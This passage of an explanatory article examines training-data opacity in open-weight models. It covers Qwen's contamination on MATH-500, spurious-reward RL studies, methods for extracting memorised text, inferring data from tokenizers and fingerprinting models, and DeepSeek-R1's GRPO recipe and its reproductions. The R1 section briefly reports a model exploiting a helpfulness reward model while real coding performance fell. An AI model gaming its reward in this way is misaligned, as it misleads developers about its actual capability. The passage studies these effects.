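Leaks can also distort measured improvement. Suppose the same model at first recalled only 60 of the 100 leaked answers and scored 52%. A new training method that only helped it recall 35 more would appear to add seven points.

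An outsider without the training data knows only the 59%, which is consistent with many combinations of c, a and m. Access to the data would let anyone find the 100 questions, drop them and recalculate.

### Asking Qwen to finish the question

Alibaba has not released the training data for Qwen, its family of open-weight models. Qwen is "the de facto standard in post-training research", according to *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025), so a leak of test data into its training data would affect the results of many papers.

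In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each model the first 60% of every question in several maths benchmarks and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark (number of questions) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
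| MinervaMath (272) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. When given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the problem and then solved it.

The last two benchmarks in the table came out after Qwen2.5. If the model were simply good at guessing how maths questions end, it should have guessed some of those too. Its failure to do so is strong evidence that many MATH-500 questions were in its training data. It does not show that Alibaba included them deliberately, and Wu and colleagues point out that GitHub hosts benchmark problems together with their solutions.

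*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination in other model families too. Its scores for MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, are 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model used as the baseline. These scores are not comparable with Wu and colleagues' figures because the measures differ, but the high score for a Llama model is a reason not to treat the whole Llama family as an uncontaminated control.

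### Rewards from a coin flip

In the second study, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) modified a common form of post-training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The researchers replaced this check with progressively worse ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and they tested it again after 300 steps.

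| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

With Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly left the score unchanged or lowered it. Shao and colleagues then tried two published methods that need little or no supervision. Both worked on Qwen but often failed on the other families.

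The researchers traced part of the effect to the model's tendency to write Python code. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4%, while the same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The researchers suppose that Qwen2.5-Math saw many maths solutions with code during pretraining, which anyone with the training data could check.

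### Memory, habit or a weak starting score

Wu and colleagues think that memorization explains most of the gain. They generated new arithmetic problems of five and ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random ones gave no reliable gain, and inverted ones ruined the model. Results from *Spurious Rewards* fit this account. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3, but on AIME 2025, which postdates the model's training data, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The arithmetic experiment is not conclusive, however, because it changed more than the absence of leaked questions. Long sums differ greatly from competition problems, and Wu and colleagues also switched from all-or-nothing rewards to graded ones.

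Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. After training with spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more certain of the MATH-500 answers even as it got worse at predicting the text as a whole, which did not happen with Llama or OLMo. They traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons there. Scores on MinervaMath, their second main example of contamination, rose sharply under spurious rewards, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete almost none of its questions, so memory of the exact text can hardly explain the rise.

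In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues gave more emphasis to a quirk of GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so random rewards should raise a token's probability as often as they lower it. But GRPO also limits each change, typically to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches its upper limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so only decreases are restricted. Over many updates, the model's most likely behaviour becomes even more likely. This is compatible with both earlier accounts, since that behaviour could be writing code or reciting a memorised answer.

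Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both the limit and contamination as explanations. In their runs the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen often did better without it. Shao and colleagues had found no such improvement, but their results without the limit varied a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues also used random rewards to raise a Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6%. This is weak evidence against contamination, because by their own account both the Llama model's base model and the model it learned from were contaminated on this test. Their stronger evidence is that a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which may also be contaminated, did not gain as much. They propose instead that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already right, so random rewards go to fewer wrong ones. Alibaba researchers co-wrote papers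 on both sides of this argument.

Some of the reported gain may not be real. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu rechecked seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and failed to find the claimed improvements because the papers had understated the models' scores before training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues themselves found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 19 points without any training, nearly as much as the coin flips added.

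The most informative follow-up, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used OLMo 2, a model with nothing withheld. It compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from slightly later, after five billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The researchers trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, the average gains were 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. When the later checkpoint had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7.

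The first comparison is weak because one of the later checkpoint's 16 runs jumped from 13.5% to 80%, which accounts for nearly all of its 4.5-point average gain. The second is stronger, and no model could have memorised these problems. So random rewards can sometimes bring out an ability that a model has but rarely uses, depending on its earlier training. On MATH-500, Qwen probably benefits from both this and leaked questions, though nobody outside Alibaba can say how much each contributes.

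### What this means for papers built on Qwen

Wu and colleagues' results cast doubt on Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. *Spurious Rewards* casts doubt on the inference that a reward must have taught the model something because the score went up. Neither of these 2025 studies shows that research on Qwen is wrong in general. These doubts apply most to papers that propose a training method with weak supervision and test it only on Qwen and only on old benchmarks.

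For example, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports how two models responded to faulty rewards in training. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. The Qwen result alone would suggest that such errors hardly matter.

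Results are more reliable when papers use correct rewards and recent tests. *Seirênes* (2026) includes contests from February 2026, long after Qwen2.5's release, and its training method still raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2026 from 5.3% to 17.8%, or from about two correct answers to about five out of 30.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and running a spurious-reward version as a control. Both precautions require extra computing on every project, and neither corrects scores that have already been published. If Alibaba searched its training data for the common benchmarks and published the list of matches, researchers could remove those questions from their old results without retraining any models.

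## What outsiders can recover from the weights

Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, but researchers asked the model to finish MATH-500 questions and found strong evidence that the data contained many of them. Outsiders have since developed more general ways to recover what a developer left out, using either the weights or the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers release the tokenizer with the weights because the model cannot run without it.

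### Passages a model has memorised

Language models store some of their training text almost word for word. To check a particular passage, a researcher needs the weights and a copy of the passage. The researcher feeds in the first part and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token that really comes next. The product of these probabilities is p, the chance that the model would write the rest exactly. For a continuation of 50 tokens,

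p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or only about 0.52%. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In this example, 100 attempts have a 40% chance of producing the passage, and 580 attempts have a 95% chance.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, checked this formula by drawing 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the predicted and observed rates matched. They also showed why the older test, a single attempt in which the model always picks its most likely token, misses so much. In one case the first 36 tokens were right, but the correct 37th was the model's second choice. The older test recorded a failure, although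 the chance of success in one ordinary attempt, p, was 16.2%, and the chance of at least one success in ten was about 83%. Anyone with the weights can calculate p without making any attempts, because one pass over the passage gives the probability of each token.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 14 models and 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used to train Llama. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 tokens and calculating p for the next 50. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages with p above a given value, for three models trained on Books3.

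| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p ≥ 1% | Same book, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | Same book, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of an entire Harry Potter book. But only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages could be extracted from the same model, and it had memorised less than 2% of most of the 200 books tested. *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the suit against Meta, was in the training data, yet almost none of it could be extracted. Failure to extract a text therefore does not show that the developer never used it.

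Successful extraction can reveal training data that the developer did not disclose. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had not said whether they used Books3, but Cooper and colleagues extracted distinctive passages from DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 and concluded that all three had very likely trained on at least parts of some books in the collection. Passages with an extraction probability (p) of at least 0.1% covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist* in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B. The method cannot identify the file that a passage came from. For example, models from several developers had memorised the same famous lines of *Beloved*, which they could have learned from websites that quote the novel.

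The main source of error is text that a good model could guess without having seen it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and about 1.84% of comparable passages written after the training, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guesswork. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

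This error has already come up in preparations for lawsuits. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after some extra training. Prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite it, and Cooper (2026) published a rebuttal, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The original paper's headline figure counts any match of five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, and the original paper did not report the same test on books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine.

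Counting only exact matches underestimates how much text can be extracted, because a changed comma counts as a failure. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed up to five token edits in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from the largest OLMo 2 model rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

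A model can also memorise a passage that is practically impossible to extract. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books with a later one by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training. Once they had removed quotations from older works, no passage in the later books had a probability above about 10⁻²¹. Using the limit set by the later book in its pair, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of success, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Anyone with the weights can calculate that passage's probability in one pass.

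### The order of a tokenizer's merges

Developers train tokenizers on text too. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes. It finds the most common pair of neighbours in its training text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. It might join "t" and "h" early on, and later "th" and "e". The finished tokenizer contains the list of merges in order, because it has to apply them to new text in the same order.

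*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a tokenizer's merge list is a record of frequencies. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, joined a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the developer's data mixture contained a lot of code. The method needs the merge list and a sample of text from each language or category. At every step, the merge on the list must have been at least as frequent in the developer's mixture as any alternative.

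Suppose that one pair of characters occurs 13 times per thousand in code and twice in English, and another occurs once in code and 10 times in English. If the tokenizer merged the first pair before the second, the share x of code must satisfy

13x + 2(1 − x) ≥ x + 10(1 − x)

which means that x is at least 0.4. Thousands of merges give a vast number of such inequalities, and a standard optimisation method, linear programming, finds the mixture that violates them least.

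The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on text in ten languages, and its estimates of each language's share were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points. The typical error was more than a percentage point for different kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because they share much of their vocabulary. The method estimated that non-English text made up 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer, up from about 3% for GPT-3.5's, and that code made up about 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's.

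These figures describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For Llama 1, Meta reported that 82% of the model's training data came from web crawls and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues estimated 11% web text and 23% books for the tokenizer, and suspect that Meta trained it on a different mixture. For Llama 3, Meta copied 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added about 28,000 of its own. The added merges suggest that the tokenizer's training text was 48% non-English, while Meta reported only "more than 5%" for the model. A merge list is therefore good evidence of which languages a developer wanted to support, but not of how much text in each language the model was trained on.

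### Rare tokens in gpt-oss

The weights can show whether a particular token appeared in a model's training data. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, most of them taken from GPT-4o's tokenizer. The model card, *gpt-oss*, describes the pretraining data only as trillions of tokens of text focused on science and technology, coding, and general knowledge.

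A September 2025 blog post, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined the model's embeddings, which represent each token as a row of numbers. Its author measured the length of every row, on the theory that tokens absent from the training data would have short ones. Many of the longest rows for non-English tokens belonged to Chinese phrases from adult and gambling websites. One reader objected that many factors affect a row's length and that the theory assumes training details OpenAI may not have disclosed.

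The author's second test does not depend on that theory. A model receives each token as a single unit, without the characters in it, so it can translate a one-token phrase only if that token appeared in its training data. The author asked several models to translate about 50 of the Chinese phrases, four times each. The larger gpt-oss model was right every time on 10 of the 49 phrases in the results and wrong every time on 26. Claude 4, the control, translated all of them.

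So gpt-oss trained on some of these phrases, but OpenAI could have obtained them without crawling the websites themselves. GitHub hosts both spam pages containing such phrases and blocklists for moderation filters. Phrases with more search hits on GitHub got more correct translations, with a rank correlation of 0.448. This is weak evidence at best that the phrases came from GitHub, since a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere too.

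### Whether one model derives from another

Ancestry tests compare the weights of two models to estimate whether one was developed from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on the arbitrary order of neurons in a layer. Shuffling the neurons, along with their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A fine-tuned copy inherits the original's neuron order, whereas similar neurons in two models trained from different random starting weights would line up only by chance. The test measures how similar the two models are, then repeats the measurement with many shuffled copies of one of them. If the real pair matches better than all of 99 shuffled versions, the probability of such a result between independent models is at most 1 in 100.

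This holds whatever text the models trained on, and the test still works after a good deal of fine-tuning. Someone hiding a copy could defeat it by shuffling the neurons, so Zhu and colleagues added a second test that pairs neurons by how they respond to the same input. The second test gives no exact probability, but it reliably separated related models from unrelated ones, even across different architectures. It also identified which parts of Llama 3.1 8B remained when Meta cut it down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

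Other methods produce only a similarity score, and the main risk is mistaking shared training data for copying. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave each model 250 factual prompts and compared the words that its late layers favoured. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model scored 0.39 on average and models with no known relationship 0.22, but models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48. A threshold low enough to catch the fine-tuned copies would therefore also flag models whose developers had only used the same public dataset. In a test on five small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the correct base model was always among the top two candidates, but the average rank of 1.8 means that it came first only once.

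*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (July 2025) accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The paper compared statistical patterns in the two models' attention weights and found an average correlation of 0.927, far higher than is usual between models. It attributed this to Huawei expanding Qwen into a model with many experts and training it further. Within days, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied basing Pangu on further training of another company's model and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

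The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove the accusation. It comes without an estimate of how likely such a match is to arise by chance, and the *TokenPrint* results show that a similarity score can be high without any copying. The neuron-matching test would be stronger evidence because it works even when the architecture has changed. Huawei could settle the question by publishing its earliest checkpoints, which would contain either nearly random numbers or something close to Qwen's weights. *AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes another fingerprint, warns that a wrong finding could lead to legal accusations against legitimate developers and recommends human review alongside the technical test.

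### Whether one document was in the training data

A membership test judges whether a given document was in a model's training data. It typically scores how well the model predicts the document, sometimes using only the least expected tokens, and compares the score with a cut-off. This is harder than finding memorised passages, because the test must classify even a page that appeared once among trillions of training tokens, while a researcher looking for memorised passages can ignore any text with an ordinary probability.

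*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues in which many tests for whether a document was in a model's training data did little better than chance on models trained on the Pile, a public dataset. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives several reasons. One document leaves a faint signal, and outsiders can rarely assemble comparable text that they know the developer did not use. Near-duplicates also blur the question itself, because a model may have been trained on three reprints of a news article but never on the original.

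Some reported successes of membership tests came from flawed testing. Researchers treated documents from before a model's training cut-off as members of the training data and later documents as non-members. The two groups differ in topics and vocabulary, so a test can tell them apart without detecting whether the model was trained on them. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, describes results from such comparisons as unreliable. It reports that membership tests have had limited success on pretraining data and work much better on fine-tuning data.

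It is easier to determine whether training data included a whole website than a single page, and the tokenizer helps here too. A rare string becomes a token only if it occurs often enough in the tokenizer's training text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's data, which is a token in OpenAI's tokenizers. Jain and colleagues measured how much of a site's text falls on such rare tokens and compared the result with tokenizers they had trained without that site. With a vocabulary of 200,000, their method ranked a site from the training data above one from outside it 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

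That result is still too weak to justify accusing anyone. With the cut-off set to flag only 1% of sites that were not in the training data, the method caught 36.8% of those that were. If 500 of 1,000 candidate sites were in the data, it would flag 184 of them and 5 of the others. If only 10 were, it would flag about 4 of them and 10 of the others. The method also needs text similar to the developer's own for comparison. The researchers had such text, but outsiders can only approximate it when the developer withholds its data.

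### What the weights do not give back

None of these methods recovers the full proportions of a model's training data. A memorised book may have been in the data once or a hundred times, and a merge list reflects only the text used to train the tokenizer. The methods don't recover a developer's filtering rules either. OpenAI says that it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had built for GPT-4o. Outsiders can test the models on biology, but they cannot work out which documents OpenAI removed, because a model responds to discarded text much as it responds to training text it did not memorise.

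The order of training examples leaves a trace in a model because later examples weaken the effects of earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this trace in another ancestry test, which checks whether a suspect model's text correlates with the order in which the original developer presented its training examples. The test can only check a known order, and normally only the developer has a record of it.

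## Training recipes and attempts to reproduce them

The weights do not reveal the whole recipe, so anyone who wants to repeat the training has to work from the developer's written description. How much that description must include depends on what they want to reproduce.

### Three meanings of "reproduce"

In the strictest sense, reproducing a model means re-running its training exactly and ending up with the same weights. This requires the starting weights, every training example in its original order, the training code, all the settings, the random seeds and very similar hardware. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Puro-2B* that open-weight releases generally withhold the exact pretraining data, its order and the complete state of the training run. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to re-run because the model trains on answers it has just written. If one randomly chosen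 token differs early on, the next update to the weights differs too, and the two runs diverge.

In a looser sense, reproducing a recipe means matching its result. Researchers follow the described method with their own code and data, then check whether their model scores about as well as the original. They need a description of the method, the main settings, similar data and a base model of similar strength.

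Researchers can also try to confirm a scientific claim, such as that a certain kind of training improves reasoning. Using a different model and different data then helps, because a claim that holds for only one company's model is of little use. But researchers still need to know enough about the base model's training to rule out other explanations for the result.

DeepSeek-R1 is a good case for comparing these aims because many groups tried to reproduce it after its release in January 2025, and DeepSeek later published a much fuller account of its training.

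### How GRPO works

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek built two versions from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. It trained one, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The main claim of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is that a model can learn to reason this way, through trial and error and without worked examples. For the other version, R1, DeepSeek alternated between training on worked examples and reinforcement learning, mainly to make the working readable.

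The training algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question, it goes through these steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers. It picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program scores each answer by fixed rules. A maths answer gets 1 if the final result matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. For a coding problem, the program runs tests. A smaller rule rewards the model for marking where its working begins and ends.
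3. The software calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and leave the formatting rule aside. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the advantages are

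correct: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The two sides balance, since 4 × 1.73 and 12 × 0.58 are both about 6.9. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been 3.87, so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, made this point to Science News. The method therefore needs a base model that is already right some of the time. If the model solves a question in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 is 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%. At 10%, the chance is about 81%.

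The full quantity that training maximises adds two restraints:

(1/16) Σᵢ [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL ]

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, and ρᵢ is the updated model's probability of writing that answer divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so a larger change in a single update earns no extra reward. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

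An older algorithm, PPO, compares each answer's score with a prediction from a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

### What DeepSeek added after peer review

DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint described GRPO's formula, the scoring rules, the prompt and the order of the training stages. It omitted the values of the formula's parameters ε and β, and its only appendix was a list of contributors. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a May 2025 survey of attempts to replicate the model, reported that many critical details remained undisclosed. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper in September 2025, and DeepSeek posted a revised preprint in January 2026.

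| Detail | January 2025 preprint | After review |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO formula and scoring rules | Yes | Yes |
| Learning rate for R1-Zero | No | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Questions and answers per step | No | 32 questions, 512 answers |
| Length of the R1-Zero run | "Thousands" of steps | 10,400 steps |
| Limit on answer length | No | Yes, with an increase at step 8,200 |
| Questions with checkable answers | No | 26,000 maths, 17,000 coding, 22,000 science, 15,000 logic |
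| Questions scored by reward models | No | 66,000 on helpfulness, 12,000 on harmlessness |
| R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 | 71.0% | 77.9% |

The reward models in the table are neural networks that score answers no simple rule can check, such as creative writing. DeepSeek used them for R1 but left them out of R1-Zero because a model can learn to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. The revised paper shows an example of this, in which the reward for helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

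Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, in response to the reviewers, the team toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. So the reviewers very likely prompted the breakdown of the data and the long new section of safety tests. They probably prompted the training settings too, although DeepSeek could have added those unasked. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, works at Hugging Face, which had been trying to reproduce R1 since January, so he was well placed to know what was missing.

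R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and in the preprint DeepSeek wrote that this was "not the result of external adjustments" but a development within the model. The revised version discloses that DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length at step 8,200, which readers of the preprint had no way to know. It also includes a count of how often the model wrote "wait", which DeepSeek treats as a sign of reflection. The word appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But the higher limit may have caused part of the spike, since the two came so close together, though it can't explain the earlier growth in answer length.

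The 6.9-point change in the AIME score, about two problems on a 30-problem test, also matters to anyone trying to match the result. R1-Zero's scores on MATH-500 and two coding benchmarks are the same in both versions, so DeepSeek more likely retested the same model than replaced it.

### The missing training data

Some of the new figures are inconsistent. A run of 10,400 steps with 32 questions each uses 332,800 questions, counting repeats. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. But it lists only about 80,000 with checkable answers, which the run would have gone through more than four times. The list may describe a filtered set, or the set for R1 instead of R1-Zero, and anyone with the questions could check.

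In the revised preprint, DeepSeek says that it releases its post-training data "to the public at xxx" and that it gave the data to the reviewers as an attachment. The "xxx" is evidently a placeholder that nobody replaced with an address. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), omits the sentence about releasing the data and refers only to a "data sample" on GitHub. The reviewers could therefore examine material that neither version makes available to readers in full. Readers can see from a sample what the questions look like, but they can't determine how many there were or whether any overlap with a benchmark.

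DeepSeek also leaves training code out of its list of released materials, which covers the weights and the code for running the model. It describes its training software in prose instead. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat R1's training exactly, and doing so would be expensive even with the data, since R1-Zero alone took about 101,000 GPU-hours.

### The reproductions

Hugging Face announced Open-R1 in January 2025 as a fully open reproduction of R1. It planned to distil R1's reasoning into smaller models, then repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally combine the two, as DeepSeek had done for R1. By April, Hugging Face had published its code, a maths dataset called OpenR1-Math-220k and benchmark results. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao et al., 2025), which reviewed the reproductions that month, describes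 these results as competitive with R1's and calls Open-R1 one of the most comprehensive and transparent reproductions.

Most other groups worked with much smaller models than R1, which has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek's own experiments on small models provide a yardstick.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps | 47.0% |
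| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | About 800,000 examples made with R1 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B | The same examples | 28.9% |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | A distilled model, then reinforcement learning on 40,000 maths problems | 43.1% |
| Ji and colleagues, 1.5B | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, then GRPO in two stages | 42.3% |
| Dr. GRPO, 7B | A corrected version of GRPO | 43.3% |

Distillation is the easiest way to match R1's results. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model scored more than 25 points higher than the 32B model it trained by reinforcement learning. OpenThinker-32B matched or surpassed the distilled model on some tests after training on 114,000 examples, about 14% as many as DeepSeek used. But distillation does not test the recipe that produced R1, because training on R1's answers could succeed even if DeepSeek's account of its reinforcement learning were wrong.

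The projects that repeated the reinforcement learning are better evidence. For TinyZero, researchers at UC Berkeley trained a 3B model for less than $30, and it began to correct itself on arithmetic and logic puzzles. For SimpleRL-Reason, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only 8,000 maths problems, with no worked examples, and reported strong results on several maths tests. The second result is weaker because the model's earlier training data probably included many questions from the MATH-500 test, and the model improves even when the rewards are random.

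DeepSeek ran a more careful check using Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The web pages in its training data therefore could not have contained the long reasoning that such models write. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. On AIME 2025, which the base model could not have memorised, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Alibaba's version is not the model DeepSeek started from, so the gap doesn't measure the gain exactly, but it is large enough to support the claim.

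### Which missing details mattered

The choice of base model mattered most. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on 7B and 16B models and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. It succeeded with models of 32B and above, and recommends that other researchers use large models. Yet Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% with a 7B model, and DeepSeek's own check also succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialised maths model. Size therefore isn't the only factor, and what a base model learned in pretraining probably accounts for much of the difference. DeepSeek describes its pretraining data less than any other part of the recipe.

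The difficulty of the questions affects how well a model learns, as GRPO's arithmetic suggests. Ji and colleagues trained the same 1.5B model on three sets of questions, on which its average reward at the start was 0.58, 0.50 and 0.17. It learned best from the first set, which contained only questions that it solved some of the time. On the hardest set it often produced no correct answer, and it learned more slowly. DeepSeek says only that its maths problems range from regional contests to international Olympiads. Ji and colleagues could sort their questions by difficulty because DeepSeek had released the weights of R1 and its distilled models. They ran these models on each question and measured how often each model solved it.

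Reproducers also had to work out the limit on answer length for themselves. As a model learns to write longer answers, some reach the limit before they are finished, and the scoring program marks them wrong. Ji and colleagues raised their limit from 16,000 to 24,000 tokens partway through and stopped counting cut-off answers in training. They switched to harder questions at the same time, so their later gains can't be attributed to the limit alone. DeepScaleR's developers also raised their limit in stages. Both groups did this months before DeepSeek disclosed that it had raised its own limit.

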